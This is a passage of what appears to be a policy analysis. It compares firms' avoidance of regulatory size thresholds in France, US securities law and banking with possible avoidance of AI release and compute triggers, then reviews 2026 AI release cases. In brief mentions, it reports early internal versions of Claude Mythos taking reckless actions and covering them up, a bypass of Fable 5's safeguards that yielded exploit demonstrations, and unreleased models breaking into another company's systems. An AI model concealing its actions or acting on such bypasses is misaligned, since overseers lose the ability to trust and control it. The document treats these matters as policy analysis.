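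Comparing firms on either side of a threshold can similarly mislead, because it treats firms the threshold deterred from crossing as unaffected. When Jysmä and colleagues made that comparison, abolishing the tax seemed to have almost no effect. After correcting for the deterred firms, they estimated that the threshold had reduced affected firms' employment, capital and value added by about 10%. The correction assumes that the deterred firms were otherwise similar to the rest below the threshold. If some were already larger and had merely reported less depreciation, part of the estimated growth was only a change in reporting.

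The same problem would affect a test of release rules that compared AI companies covered by a law with companies outside it. A developer that kept its training runs below 10^26 operations to avoid California's law would be in the comparison group, even though the law had changed its behaviour.

### France's 50-employee rules

When French firms reach 50 employees, they must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, start a profit-sharing scheme, and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) reports 9,916 cases of a firm with 49 employees in tax records from 1994 to 2000, but only 4,140 of a firm with 50.

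#### A tax on every worker

Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of these duties from the sizes of firms both near the threshold and far above it. In most countries, the number of firms falls with size along a curve called a power law. The French curve has a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip that ends at about 59, after which it returns to the usual slope but at a lower level.

The bulge and the dip occur because firms near the threshold avoid crossing it. The lower number of firms at sizes above 59 employees is the main evidence for a cost per worker. A flat fee would hardly matter to a firm with 1,000 employees, so it should leave the number of firms that size about the same, but a cost for every worker makes all firms above the threshold smaller.

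Using data on manufacturing firms in 2000, they calculated that the rules act like a 2.3% tax on labour. They also estimated a negative fixed cost, a saving worth about 94% of one worker's yearly pay. They suggest that firms become more efficient once the rules force them to keep better records. The 2.3% figure depends on an assumption about how quickly extra workers become less productive as a firm grows, and other assumptions they tried gave results from 0.7% to 5.9%.

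In the version published in 2016, Garicano and colleagues put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Almost all of the lower figure is what firms spend on complying, and only about 0.02% of GDP is output lost because too many people work in the wrong firms. Compliance spending is a pure loss only if nobody benefits from it. The researchers found no drop in pay at firms above 50 employees, which suggests workers do not value the extra protections enough to accept lower wages for them.

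The higher estimate, 3.4%, assumes that French wages can fall by only 70% of the amount needed to keep everyone employed, so it includes the loss of about 140,000 jobs. A frontier AI law that covers a handful of companies would not cause unemployment in this way, so the estimate is little help in working out what such a law would cost.

#### A cost that firms pay once

Gourio and Roys think firms bear most of the cost the first time they reach 50 employees. A manager has to learn the rules and hire advisers, and a works council may be hard to dissolve if the firm later shrinks. If they are right, firms that have crossed the threshold before should be much less reluctant to cross it again. Firms with 49 employees outnumbered those with 50 by 2.4 to 1 overall, but by only about 1.5 to 1 among firms that had previously had more than 55. Gourio and Roys estimate a one-off cost of about a year's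 pay for an average worker, plus a continuing payroll tax of just 0.04%.

The table gives what each estimate would mean for firms of different sizes, in units of one average worker's yearly pay.

| Employees | Garicano and colleagues: cost each year | Gourio and Roys: cost on first reaching 50 | Gourio and Roys: cost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.4 | Already paid | 0.04 |
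| 1,000 | 22 | Already paid | 0.4 |

The two estimates imply similar total costs over about five years for a firm that has just reached 50 employees, but their yearly costs for a firm with 1,000 employees differ by a factor of more than 50. Much of the disagreement over the national cost therefore concerns firms far from the threshold.

Gourio and Roys find that removing the rules that start at 50 employees would raise output by 0.27% if the number of firms stayed the same. If firms could enter freely, the gain net of the cost of starting firms would be only about 0.02% to 0.03%. Applying the rules to every firm would cut output by about 2.5%. On their estimates, the benefit of exempting small firms far exceeds the harm from the distortion it causes at 50 employees.

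Garicano and colleagues object that firms tend to get stuck at 49 employees even if they had 50 or more at some point in the previous five years, which a one-time cost does not explain. But the Finnish study weakens their evidence for a large cost per worker. A threshold that deters growth also reduces the number of much larger firms, which on a chart looks like the lower curve they attribute to a tax on every worker. Part of their 2.3% estimate may therefore reflect firms that never grew past the threshold rather than a cost that large firms still pay.

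### Fewer workers, or fewer workers on the form

These studies rely mainly on the number of employees that firms declare in an annex to their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated this number from social security records, which contain the start and end dates of every job. They used the tax form's definition (the average of the headcounts at the end of each quarter), and the peak at 49 employees disappeared in the recalculated figures.

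Ordinary mistakes do not easily explain the difference. At sizes where firms gain nothing by understating, about half declare fewer employees than the records contain, but the share rises to about 70% around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees in the records are unusually likely to understate by exactly one, and firms with 51 by exactly two. The pattern is weaker but continues among firms more than 20 employees above the threshold.

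Firms can safely understate the number of employees they declare because it generally doesn't affect their taxes. Labour inspectors look for workers missing from the payroll, and the researchers found no sign in thousands of pages of official reports that inspectors check firm size. France's statistics office considered the declared number so unreliable that it stopped using it where it had better data.

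The legal headcount for works councils differs from the size a firm declares. It is based on full-time equivalents over many months, and workers and unions usually cannot calculate it. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, explain that a union looking for firms without a works council has to rely on the declared size, which commercial websites publish. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared size reaches 50, but barely changes when the researchers' estimate of the legal headcount reaches 50.

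Firms can exploit the complexity of counting employees even when challenged. In a dispute over profit-sharing in 2005, one auditor calculated that a firm had 50.31 employees in November 2004, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. France's highest civil court accepted the higher figure in 2017.

#### The reply

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, defend the use of declared sizes, pointing out that up to 18% of the hours in the social security data are estimates and that the data left out agency workers before 2018. Such errors could hide a real peak. The estimated hours are a good reason to doubt the full-time-equivalent figures, but Askenazy and colleagues also found no peak in a simple headcount, which does not require hours. Random errors also would not make firms understate their size by exactly the number that brings them to 49.

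Aghion and colleagues also argue that their method does not need an exact peak at 49, because it compares firms well below the threshold with firms well above it. The same is true of the 2.3% estimate. Garicano and colleagues also found a lower curve above 50 in the social security data. So even if misreporting explains the peak, the rules may still burden larger firms. But the Finnish explanation for a lower curve still applies.

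Underreporting of headcount could explain why investment per worker rises near the threshold. Garicano and colleagues, who found this rise, took it as evidence against misreporting because they reasoned that firms had no motive to falsify their investment. But a firm with 53 workers that declares 49 will appear to invest 8% more per worker even if it reports its investment accurately. Underreporting could also explain the peak in output per worker at 49 employees, which Gourio and Roys attribute to firms hiring too few people.

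Patents provide better evidence that some firms hold back, because lying about headcount would not by itself make a firm file fewer patents. French firms generally innovate more when demand grows in their export markets, but Aghion and colleagues found a much weaker response among firms just below 50 employees. They estimate that the rules that start at 50 employees reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6% a year. The harm appears to be confined to small improvements, since firms that expect to cross the threshold anyway have a reason to aim for an innovation big enough to take them well past it.

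#### Two explanations with different remedies

Suppose a firm has enough work for 53 people. If it stops hiring at 49, four jobs and their output are lost. If it hires 53 people but reports 49, no jobs are lost, but the staff may go without a works council and a share of the profits. Either response could produce the same peak at 49 employees in the tax data.

Askenazy and colleagues estimate that firms just above the declared threshold earn about €55,000 less total profit a year than firms just below it. They attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing. Some of that money goes directly to workers, so treating it all as waste exaggerates the national loss. They also find that firms that understated their size did not grow more slowly afterwards than firms that reported 50 or more employees. But the two groups had grown at different rates beforehand, so this comparison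 cannot establish that the rules have no effect on growth.

If firms are actually staying small, checking headcounts would achieve nothing, but the government can help by making costs rise more gradually. If firms are lying about their size, it can compare their declarations with payroll records, as Askenazy and colleagues recommend. A firm that now avoids the rules by writing 49 on a form might respond to better checking by actually employing 49 people, so a government that makes misreporting harder should also consider whether the jump in costs at 50 is larger than it needs to be.

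The evidence suggests that misreporting causes most of the peak at 49. The patent results make it likely that the rules also discourage some real growth, but the size of that effect is much less certain than the 2.3% and 3.4% figures suggest.

### Who measures an AI trigger

The thresholds in AI laws use measures that differ in how easily a company could misstate them. Revenue is fairly hard to understate because auditors check it and a company trying to attract investors wants it to look high. California's revenue test includes affiliates, so splitting the company into subsidiaries would not lower the total.

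Training compute is more like the French headcount, because the company does the counting and outsiders cannot see its records. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations might be able to get below the threshold by classifying some of them as preliminary experiments. Nobody outside the company would notice unless a regulator compared the claim with independent records, such as a cloud provider's bills.

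A company cannot hide from the government that it is selling a model to the public. To avoid a release trigger, it has to keep the model from outsiders or describe their access as something exempt. Withholding the model reduces sales, just as hiring fewer people reduces a French firm's output. Describing a partner programme as evaluation is closer to a French firm reporting 49 employees when it has more. Misreporting is therefore most likely where a few partners have private access, and much less likely for a model on general sale.

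French law on works councils specified one headcount, but firms acted on a different one because workers and unions could look it up. California's provision on using a model "extensively" inside a company has a similar weakness, because only the company knows how much its staff use the model. Lawmakers who want duties to begin with internal use therefore risk writing a trigger that has little effect until someone outside the company can check that use.

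### Where the comparison fails

Withholding a flagship AI model usually costs a firm far more than not hiring a fiftieth employee, and delaying the release only postpones the report. Release rules should therefore cause less real avoidance than the French rules do.

Misreporting would also be riskier for a leading AI company than it was for French firms, which faced almost no penalty for declaring the wrong size. California can fine large developers for false statements about catastrophic risk, though it is unclear whether a false compute total would always count as one. Engineers who worked on a training run could also expose a false figure. But a company that defines "testing" broadly may not be making a false statement.

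The leading AI companies, which already publish system cards, resemble the French firms that had previously grown past 50 employees. If paperwork discourages releases, the effect should therefore be easier to find among newcomers than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Avoidance in AI could also do a kind of harm that has no close French equivalent. An AI company that withholds a model to avoid a rule can still use it for research out of public view. A French firm that stays at 49 employees makes less of its existing product than it otherwise would, and its customers can buy from someone else.

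## How firms respond to stock-market and banking thresholds

A company that lists its shares on an American stock exchange has to publish audited accounts, describe its risks and disclose executive pay. A company that stays private avoids nearly all of this and can carry on its business as before. Listing is the closest precedent for releasing an AI model because the company chooses whether and when to do it, and public disclosure follows.

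However, a company that stays private can still sell its products, and customers can examine them, while an AI company that holds back a model gives up the model's sales and outsiders cannot examine it at all. The private company gives up easy access to investors' money instead.

### Thresholds for listed companies

Listed companies face further thresholds based on their public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Ewens and colleagues studied three of these thresholds, using company filings from 1994 to 2018. The marginal company in the table would neither gain nor lose by shrinking its float to the threshold.

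| Float threshold | What companies below it avoid | Marginal company's float without the rule | Cost of the rule to that company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million (1992 to 2008) | Fuller disclosure of finances, business and executive pay | $27 million | $26,000 a year |
| $75 million (from 2002) | An outside auditor's check of financial controls, and earlier filing deadlines | $95 million | $122,000 a year |
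| $700 million (from 2012, for newly listed companies) | The auditor's check, some disclosures and prompt adoption of new accounting rules | $838 million | $713,000 a year |

Companies stayed below these thresholds mainly by borrowing more and relying less on shares. They also paid out more to shareholders, and they were more likely to release bad news in the quarter when regulators measured their float, but not in the following quarter. The researchers found no change in investment, total assets or the share of the company that insiders owned. But in Dharmapala's 2016 paper, companies that repeatedly reported a float just under $75 million appeared to invest less relative to their assets, which suggests that some avoidance affected the business itself.

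Companies that stayed below a threshold kept little out of public view. Those with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) under $25 million filed annual reports about 27% smaller than other companies' reports. Those under $75 million still published accounts, but without an auditor's opinion on their controls. The nearest AI equivalent is California's $500 million revenue test, though revenue is much harder to manipulate than float.

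#### Two versions of the estimate

In the version published in 2024, Ewens and colleagues estimated that each rule costs companies near the thresholds 1.2% to 1.8% of their market capitalization. In their April 2022 draft, they estimated 0.62% to 0.77%. The difference seems to be mostly in the denominator, because the draft's percentages are of the whole firm's value, including its debt. If the draft's yearly costs continue forever and we discount them at 7%, as the researchers do elsewhere, they equal 1.2% to 1.8% of the float of companies near the thresholds.

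The published estimate for the median listed company is 4.3% of market capitalization, up from 4.1% in the draft. It ranges from 2.1% to 6.3% under different assumptions, and is at least 2.3% if nothing prevents companies from adjusting their float.

The 4.3% figure for the median company is extrapolated from companies near the thresholds and does not apply to very large ones. Costs rise much more slowly than size: doubling a company's float raises its costs by only about a third. In the early years of the data, companies with a float of $10 million spent 10.5% of their operating earnings on these rules, while those with $1 billion spent 0.13%. For a company worth $1 trillion, the same formula gives about $14 million a year. Although $1 trillion is far outside the range of the data, the estimate shows that 4.3% would greatly exaggerate the burden on a company the size of Google.

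The method captures more than accountants' fees. If a company fears that disclosure will help its rivals, it will give up more to stay below the threshold, and the estimated cost will rise. Surveys of compliance spending would miss this competitive cost, which is the one that matters most in the AI dispute.

#### Avoidance that faded

Dharmapala's 257 extra observations below $75 million are spread over 13 years, or about 20 companies a year. They form two clusters, one just under the threshold and a larger one between $69 million and $71 million. Companies cannot control their share price on the day their value is measured, so many apparently left a safety margin.

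In 2016 Dharmapala thought the clustering persisted to the end of the period, but he had too few observations in each part of it to be sure. The published version, *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, instead describes the clustering as modest, concentrated between 2003 and 2009, and virtually absent from 2010 to 2015. It also warns that compliance costs cannot be estimated from clustering alone, because nobody can observe what companies spend on managing their float. Even so, it finds reason to doubt widespread claims that the compliance burden is large.

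Ewens and colleagues disagree with Dharmapala about the later years. They estimate that crossing $75 million cost $156,000 a year between 2008 and 2018, more than in earlier years, partly because crossing by then also required fuller disclosure. Their sample contains only companies that were below the threshold the year before, while Dharmapala's covers all companies that file reports. That might explain some of the disagreement, but Dharmapala found similar results in an earlier paper after excluding companies that had already crossed.

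If the clustering did fade, it was probably not because the law's incentives weakened, since Congress made the exemption from the auditor's check permanent in 2010. Companies and auditors may have learned to do the work more cheaply. Avoidance of an AI law could similarly be higher in its first year or two than later.

### Why fewer companies list

More than 8,000 companies traded on American exchanges in the 1990s, and around 4,000 do now, according to Columbia Business School. Business groups often blame regulation for the decline, especially the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The auditor's check at $75 million comes from this act.

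Ewens and colleagues tested this explanation on 21,066 companies with venture capital funding, of which 1,957 listed between 1992 and 2018. They calculated what the rules would cost each company if it listed, then estimated how that cost affected its decision. Removing all the costs they measured would have raised the number of listings after 2000 from about 50 a year to 71. Removing only Sarbanes-Oxley would have made almost no difference, because 82% of these companies would have been small enough to be exempt from the auditor's check.

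An extra 20 listings a year is a large effect on companies' decisions but a small part of the decline. A company's chance of listing in a given year fell from about 7% before 2000 to 0.95% afterwards, and removing the costs would have raised it only to 1.4%. On this measure, the rules explain 7.4% of the fall according to the draft and 7.3% according to the published version. They explain a larger share, 22%, of the fall in the yearly number of listings, because the number of venture-funded companies grew and total listings therefore fell less steeply than each company's chance of listing.

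Similarly, an AI release rule might change a noticeable number of decisions and still explain very little of the gap between internal and public models, so evidence that the gap mostly has other causes would not prove the rule harmless.

Lighter duties for newcomers also seem to encourage companies to go public. The JOBS Act of 2012 created the $700 million threshold, which spares newly listed companies some disclosure and the auditor's check. Ewens and colleagues estimate that the threshold added about 29 venture-backed listings a year from 2012 to 2018. They cite an earlier study that used a very different method and found 21 additional listings a year.

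Their 7% figure covers only rules with size thresholds and only venture-backed companies, which make up about half of all listings. It might also understate the effect on companies whose value lies in ideas. In *Disclosure Regulation, Intangible Capital and the Disappearance of Public Firms*, Casella, Lee and Villalvazo (2023) argue that disclosure rules have helped reduce the number of public companies because rivals can easily copy an idea once they know about it. AI companies depend unusually heavily on such ideas, but a safety report with the trade secrets removed gives rivals less to copy than a full account of a company's spending, projects and business methods.

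#### Private money

Ewens and fellow researcher Kairong Xiao attribute more of the decline to private funding. "Firms are staying private because they can now," Ewens told Columbia Business School. Companies that once needed the stock market to fund their growth can now raise very large sums from venture capital and private equity funds.

For an AI company, the equivalent is any funding that covers its costs while its best model stays in-house, such as investors' money or sales of older models. Such funding also makes it harder to separate the effect of regulation from other causes. Few companies would have stayed private to avoid an audit when that meant going without capital, but the same audit can tip the decision once private money is plentiful. Likewise, a release rule that had no effect on an AI company short of cash might begin to matter after a large funding round.

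### Entry and exit

Ewens and colleagues found no sign that regulation drives listed companies to go private. They studied 4,217 public companies between 1995 and 2017, and those facing higher regulatory costs were, if anything, slightly less likely to go private. This is partly because a company cannot recover what it has already spent on new control systems by leaving the stock market.

To go private, investors also have to buy out the other shareholders, usually with a lot of borrowed money, so saving a few hundred thousand dollars a year in compliance costs will rarely be the deciding reason to do it.

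Many companies did leave the public reporting system when they had a cheaper way to do so. In *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008) examined 484 American companies that "went dark" between 1998 and 2004, meaning they stopped reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) while their shares continued to trade. A company could generally do this if it had fewer than 300 shareholders of record. A broker holding shares for thousands of clients counted as one shareholder, so companies with many outside investors could qualify.

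The number of companies going dark rose from 67 in 2002 to 198 in 2003, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?*. After allowing for stock-market conditions and other trends, Leuz and colleagues attribute about ten of these departures a month to Sarbanes-Oxley, which would come to around 240 of the roughly 300 companies that went dark in 2003 and 2004. The timing also fits, since departures rose after Congress passed the act and again after the SEC proposed rules for internal controls, then fell when the SEC gave companies more time to comply. Transactions that took companies fully private did not increase.

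#### Saving money or avoiding scrutiny

Companies that went dark usually said they wanted to save money, and many probably did. They tended to be small, indebted and in financial trouble. Another study called *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Marosi and Massoud, 2007) also found that compliance costs played a part.

But Leuz and colleagues also found signs that some managers wanted less scrutiny. Companies were more likely to go dark if they had few independent directors, plenty of spare cash with few good uses for it, or large adjustments in their accounts of a kind that can conceal poor results. After Sarbanes-Oxley, financial distress became a weaker predictor of going dark and spare cash a stronger one. Few of the companies kept publishing financial information voluntarily, even on their own websites, where it would have cost very little.

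Share prices fell by about 10% on average over the two weeks around the news. Investors may have concluded that the company was in worse shape than they had thought, or that its managers had something to hide.

Going dark is the financial example closest to what critics fear about AI. The company stops reporting publicly altogether, even though it keeps operating and outsiders still have money at stake. The rule also appears to have caused most of the increase in companies going dark. But those companies were mostly small and struggling and no longer expected to need much new capital, whereas the leading AI companies are growing quickly and need a great deal of it.

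#### First releases and later ones

The start-up costs of a release rule would weigh most on a company's first release, but the companies that went dark suggest that the rule could also deter later ones. Those companies had already paid to set up their reporting, yet they left when leaving was cheap and they disliked what they would have to reveal. An AI company can withhold a single model even more easily, because it doesn't have to withdraw from the market or ask its shareholders. Having reported on past models therefore does little to ensure that it will release one with embarrassing test results.

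AI companies also face a weaker penalty for secrecy. Investors could see a company stop public reporting and sell its shares the same day. If an AI company decides not to release a model, its customers and investors may never find out.

### Banks that stop at $10 billion

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 put new burdens on banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises these banks, and its manual for examiners is 924 pages long. They also face a cap on what they can charge shops for debit-card payments, which roughly halved the average fee. Once their assets have exceeded $10 billion for four quarters in a row, they must test each year how they would survive a severe recession and publish the results.

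*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compared bank sizes in the five years or so before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. Among quarterly observations of banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, the share below $10 billion rose from 48% to 77%. Before the act, about 15% of the banks approaching the threshold crossed it and stayed above it for a year, compared with 7% afterwards. There was no similar shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion, so the threshold is very probably the cause.

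Some of this avoidance affected customers. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their lending more slowly and charged higher interest rates. Other banks only delayed crossing. According to *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, banks slowed their growth as they approached $10 billion, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and then sped up as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. If a bank must bear the full cost of regulation as soon as it crosses, it is better off crossing with $13 billion than with $10.1 billion.

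The cost seems to have been moderate. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) estimates from the clustering that crossing $10 billion was equivalent to a 0.41% tax on profits, with another 0.11% at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that comes to $4.16 million a year, or the pay of about 52 compliance officers. Banks' estimates were usually much larger, perhaps because banks were lobbying for relief. AI companies that oppose a rule have the same reason to exaggerate its cost.

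However, the estimate may be too low. By the same calculation, a bank with $10 billion in assets would lose only about $660,000 a year. Yet Liberty Street Economics cites a study by Fed economists that found the cap on card fees alone cost the banks it covers about $10 billion a year in total. Either the largest banks bear nearly all of that, or the clustering misses part of the cost.

Banks responded again when the rules changed. Alvero and colleagues found much less clustering after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018. In 2019, regulators replaced the single $50 billion threshold for large banks with several smaller steps. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found less clustering below $50 billion and new clustering below $100 billion and $250 billion. Several banks nonetheless grew past the new thresholds.

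These responses moved very little out of public view. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets still publishes accounts and has a regulator, although the public does not see how it would fare in a recession. The nearest AI equivalent is a company that keeps its training runs just below a compute threshold. Staying below an asset threshold also keeps a bank smaller, so it poses somewhat less risk, whereas keeping a model in-house to avoid a release trigger does not make the model any less powerful.

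### Measuring on a single day

Regulators determine a listed company's float on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter, so its share price needs to be low only on that day and can recover afterwards. This explains why companies released bad news in that quarter and not the next.

Banks can do something similar if a rule depends on their assets at the end of each quarter. Suppose a bank normally has $10.3 billion in assets, including $400 million borrowed for a few days at a time. It could repay those loans on the last day of the quarter, report $9.9 billion and borrow again the next morning. If the regulator instead used an average over the quarter's 90 days, the same one-day repayment would lower the reported figure by only about $4 million.

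These adjustments hide a company's usual position but do not change it. An AI company cannot avoid a release trigger this way, because the trigger does not depend on measurements taken on a set date. It could avoid a law that required periodic reports on the models in use on a particular date, because staff could switch back to an older model for that day. California's quarterly summaries avoid this problem by covering any assessment of risk from internal use, whenever the company made it.

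### Mortgages that moved to other lenders

Rules can also shift an activity to firms they do not cover. Shadow banks, which are lenders that take no deposits, escape much of banking regulation. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) found that these lenders' share of new American home loans grew from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015.

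To find out why, the researchers examined four ways bank regulation had tightened, including higher capital requirements and a wave of lawsuits over mortgages. In counties that depended more on the banks most affected by these changes, banks reduced their lending and shadow banks partly filled the gap. The researchers then built a model of the whole market, in which regulation accounts for about 60% of the shadow banks' growth and better online technology for about 30%. By that estimate, regulation caused about 12 points of the 20-point rise, or 12 of every 100 new mortgages. An earlier version by Buchak and colleagues put the shares at 55% and 35%, so the exact split depends on the model, but regulation is the larger cause in both.

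These loans moved outside the banking rules but stayed publicly visible. Both kinds of lender report nearly all home loans under a federal disclosure law, and the records name the lender, so the researchers could measure the shift. A similar shift of AI research into unreleased models would leave no such record.

The mortgage business also moved from one set of companies to another, whereas an AI company that withholds a model keeps the model and the work in-house. A closer parallel would be customers moving from large AI developers to smaller ones with lighter duties. Anyone studying only the large developers would then see fewer releases and might wrongly conclude that the public had lost access to good models. Seru (2019), who worked on the mortgage study, similarly argues that economists must study a rule's effects on banks and shadow banks together.

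Regulation explains far more of the change in mortgages than of the fall in listings, probably because borrowers could switch easily. Shadow banks charged about the same interest rates as banks on average, so a borrower lost little by using one. But an AI company can lose a lot by selling only its older models. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) found that even in mortgages, shadow banks replaced banks only for loans that a lender can easily sell on, because shadow banks lack the deposits to keep loans for decades.

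## What AI companies have done around release rules so far

AI models have no equivalent of the mortgage records, so the evidence comes from release dates, company statements and a few public disputes. This evidence includes no clear case of a company keeping a frontier model in-house to avoid a release rule. Governments have delayed some releases in other ways, and companies have sometimes sold a model while its safety documents were late or missing. The table lists each case with a grade for how well it shows that a rule changed what a company did.

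| Case | What happened | Evidence that a rule caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic used it internally, then gave it only to partners | Very weak |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew it for 19 days | Conclusive, but the cause was a government order to one company |
| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | OpenAI limited it to partners for 13 days | Strong for most of the delay |
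| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI models broke into another company's systems | None; the case concerns coverage |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, 2025 | Companies released models without full safety documents | None; no law yet required the documents |
| xAI's safety framework, December 2025 | xAI updated it two days before California's law took effect | Strong for the document, none for any release date |
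| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI released it despite an alleged breach of California's law | Some evidence that the law did not delay it |
| EU and UK releases, 2018 to 2026 | Companies delayed or withheld some models | Good for data protection law, weak for the AI Act |

### Known dates and estimates of the gap

Companies announce their releases but seldom say when their staff began using a model. Public documents give these intervals:

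| Model | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of main training, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Limited release, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | Public release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| Fable 5 | Withdrawal, 12 June 2026 | Return, 1 July 2026 | 19 days |
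| GPT-5.6 Sol | Limited release, 26 June 2026 | Public release, 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
| OpenAI's internal research model | In use by July 2026 | No release intended | Open-ended |

The public waited longer for GPT-4, which was released before any of these laws existed, than for a Mythos-class model in 2026. But these are only two cases, and the waits are measured from different points, one from the end of training and the other from the start of internal use.

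During a long interval, a company may still be improving a model rather than holding back a finished one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored two versions of Mythos Preview on an index of hacking ability. The version partners received in April was much stronger than an early internal one, so Anthropic was probably still improving the model for part of the 42 days.

By Epoch's index, which also gives a rough outside measure of Mythos's lead, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with two to three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At the trend's pace, a model as good at hacking would have appeared around November. A rival caught up sooner on at least one test. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench while producing about a third as much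 output. Sol went on general release three months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos, although with filters that block dangerous requests.

None of these figures covers the gap both before and after the rules took effect. Brinton's estimate of about five index points for Anthropic begins in late February 2026, after California's law was already in force. Even with earlier data, the causes would be hard to separate, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, California's law in January 2026 and federal review that summer, while models were becoming much better at hacking. California's law also probably covers every leading American developer, so there is no similar company outside it to compare them with.

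### Claude Mythos

During training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company held its first review of this kind, spending 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February. In tests, Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

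Anthropic said its decision not to release Mythos generally was "largely" due to these abilities. In a footnote to the system card, it says the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. No law required the decision either. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, no regulator could have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos or blocked its release to everyone. In 2019, before any release law existed, OpenAI also delayed GPT-2 as a precaution. But *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, describes the fear at that time as much vaguer.

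The system card is good evidence that Anthropic was not avoiding disclosure. It runs to more than 240 pages and describes early internal versions of Mythos taking reckless actions and covering up what they had done. Anthropic could have avoided California's duty to publish a report by not releasing the model to anyone. Instead it disclosed embarrassing results while giving up most of the possible sales.

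That leaves danger, scarce computing power and the wish to stay ahead as possible reasons, and danger best fits what happened next. On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. A week later it released a newer model in what it calls two configurations. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and went only to trusted partners.

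Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public got access once the safeguards were ready, as we would expect if danger had been the obstacle to release. But new chips could have arrived over the same months, so a shortage of computing power may also have contributed to the delay.

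How long the public waited for Mythos depends on what counts as the same model. In late June, *Beware delaying public deployment* put the delay at four months so far, because Mythos itself was still not public. The delay is 105 days if Fable 5 counts as the public version. The longer count makes sense for hacking ability, which Fable's safeguards restrict, while the shorter one is better for general coding and office work. It is less clear which count fits AI research, since the same note says Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research.

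### The government restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, the US government interrupted the release of two finished models. These are the clearest cases of mechanical delay, because an official decision largely determined when the public got access to each model.

#### Fable 5

Fable had been public for three days when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and covered the company's foreign employees.

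Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that led it to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its tests, less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department claimed two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

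Both claims were new in this setting. The department had not previously treated access to a model as an export, and in three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 it had concluded that access to cloud software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

From 12 June, no customer could use either model. On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

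Some internal use probably continued. The order barred Anthropic's foreign staff, but not its American staff, from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable for slightly longer. Anthropic announced it was removing access for "all users" but did not make clear whether this included its American employees. Some staff almost certainly kept running Fable, because during the suspension the company built a new filter for it that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that the order may have delayed internal use but not development.

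The order was not a release trigger in the usual sense, because the same power could apply to a model that a company never sells if foreign employees use it. But the government acted after outsiders had used Fable and found a weakness, which could strengthen the fear of a crackdown that Patel described.

#### GPT-5.6

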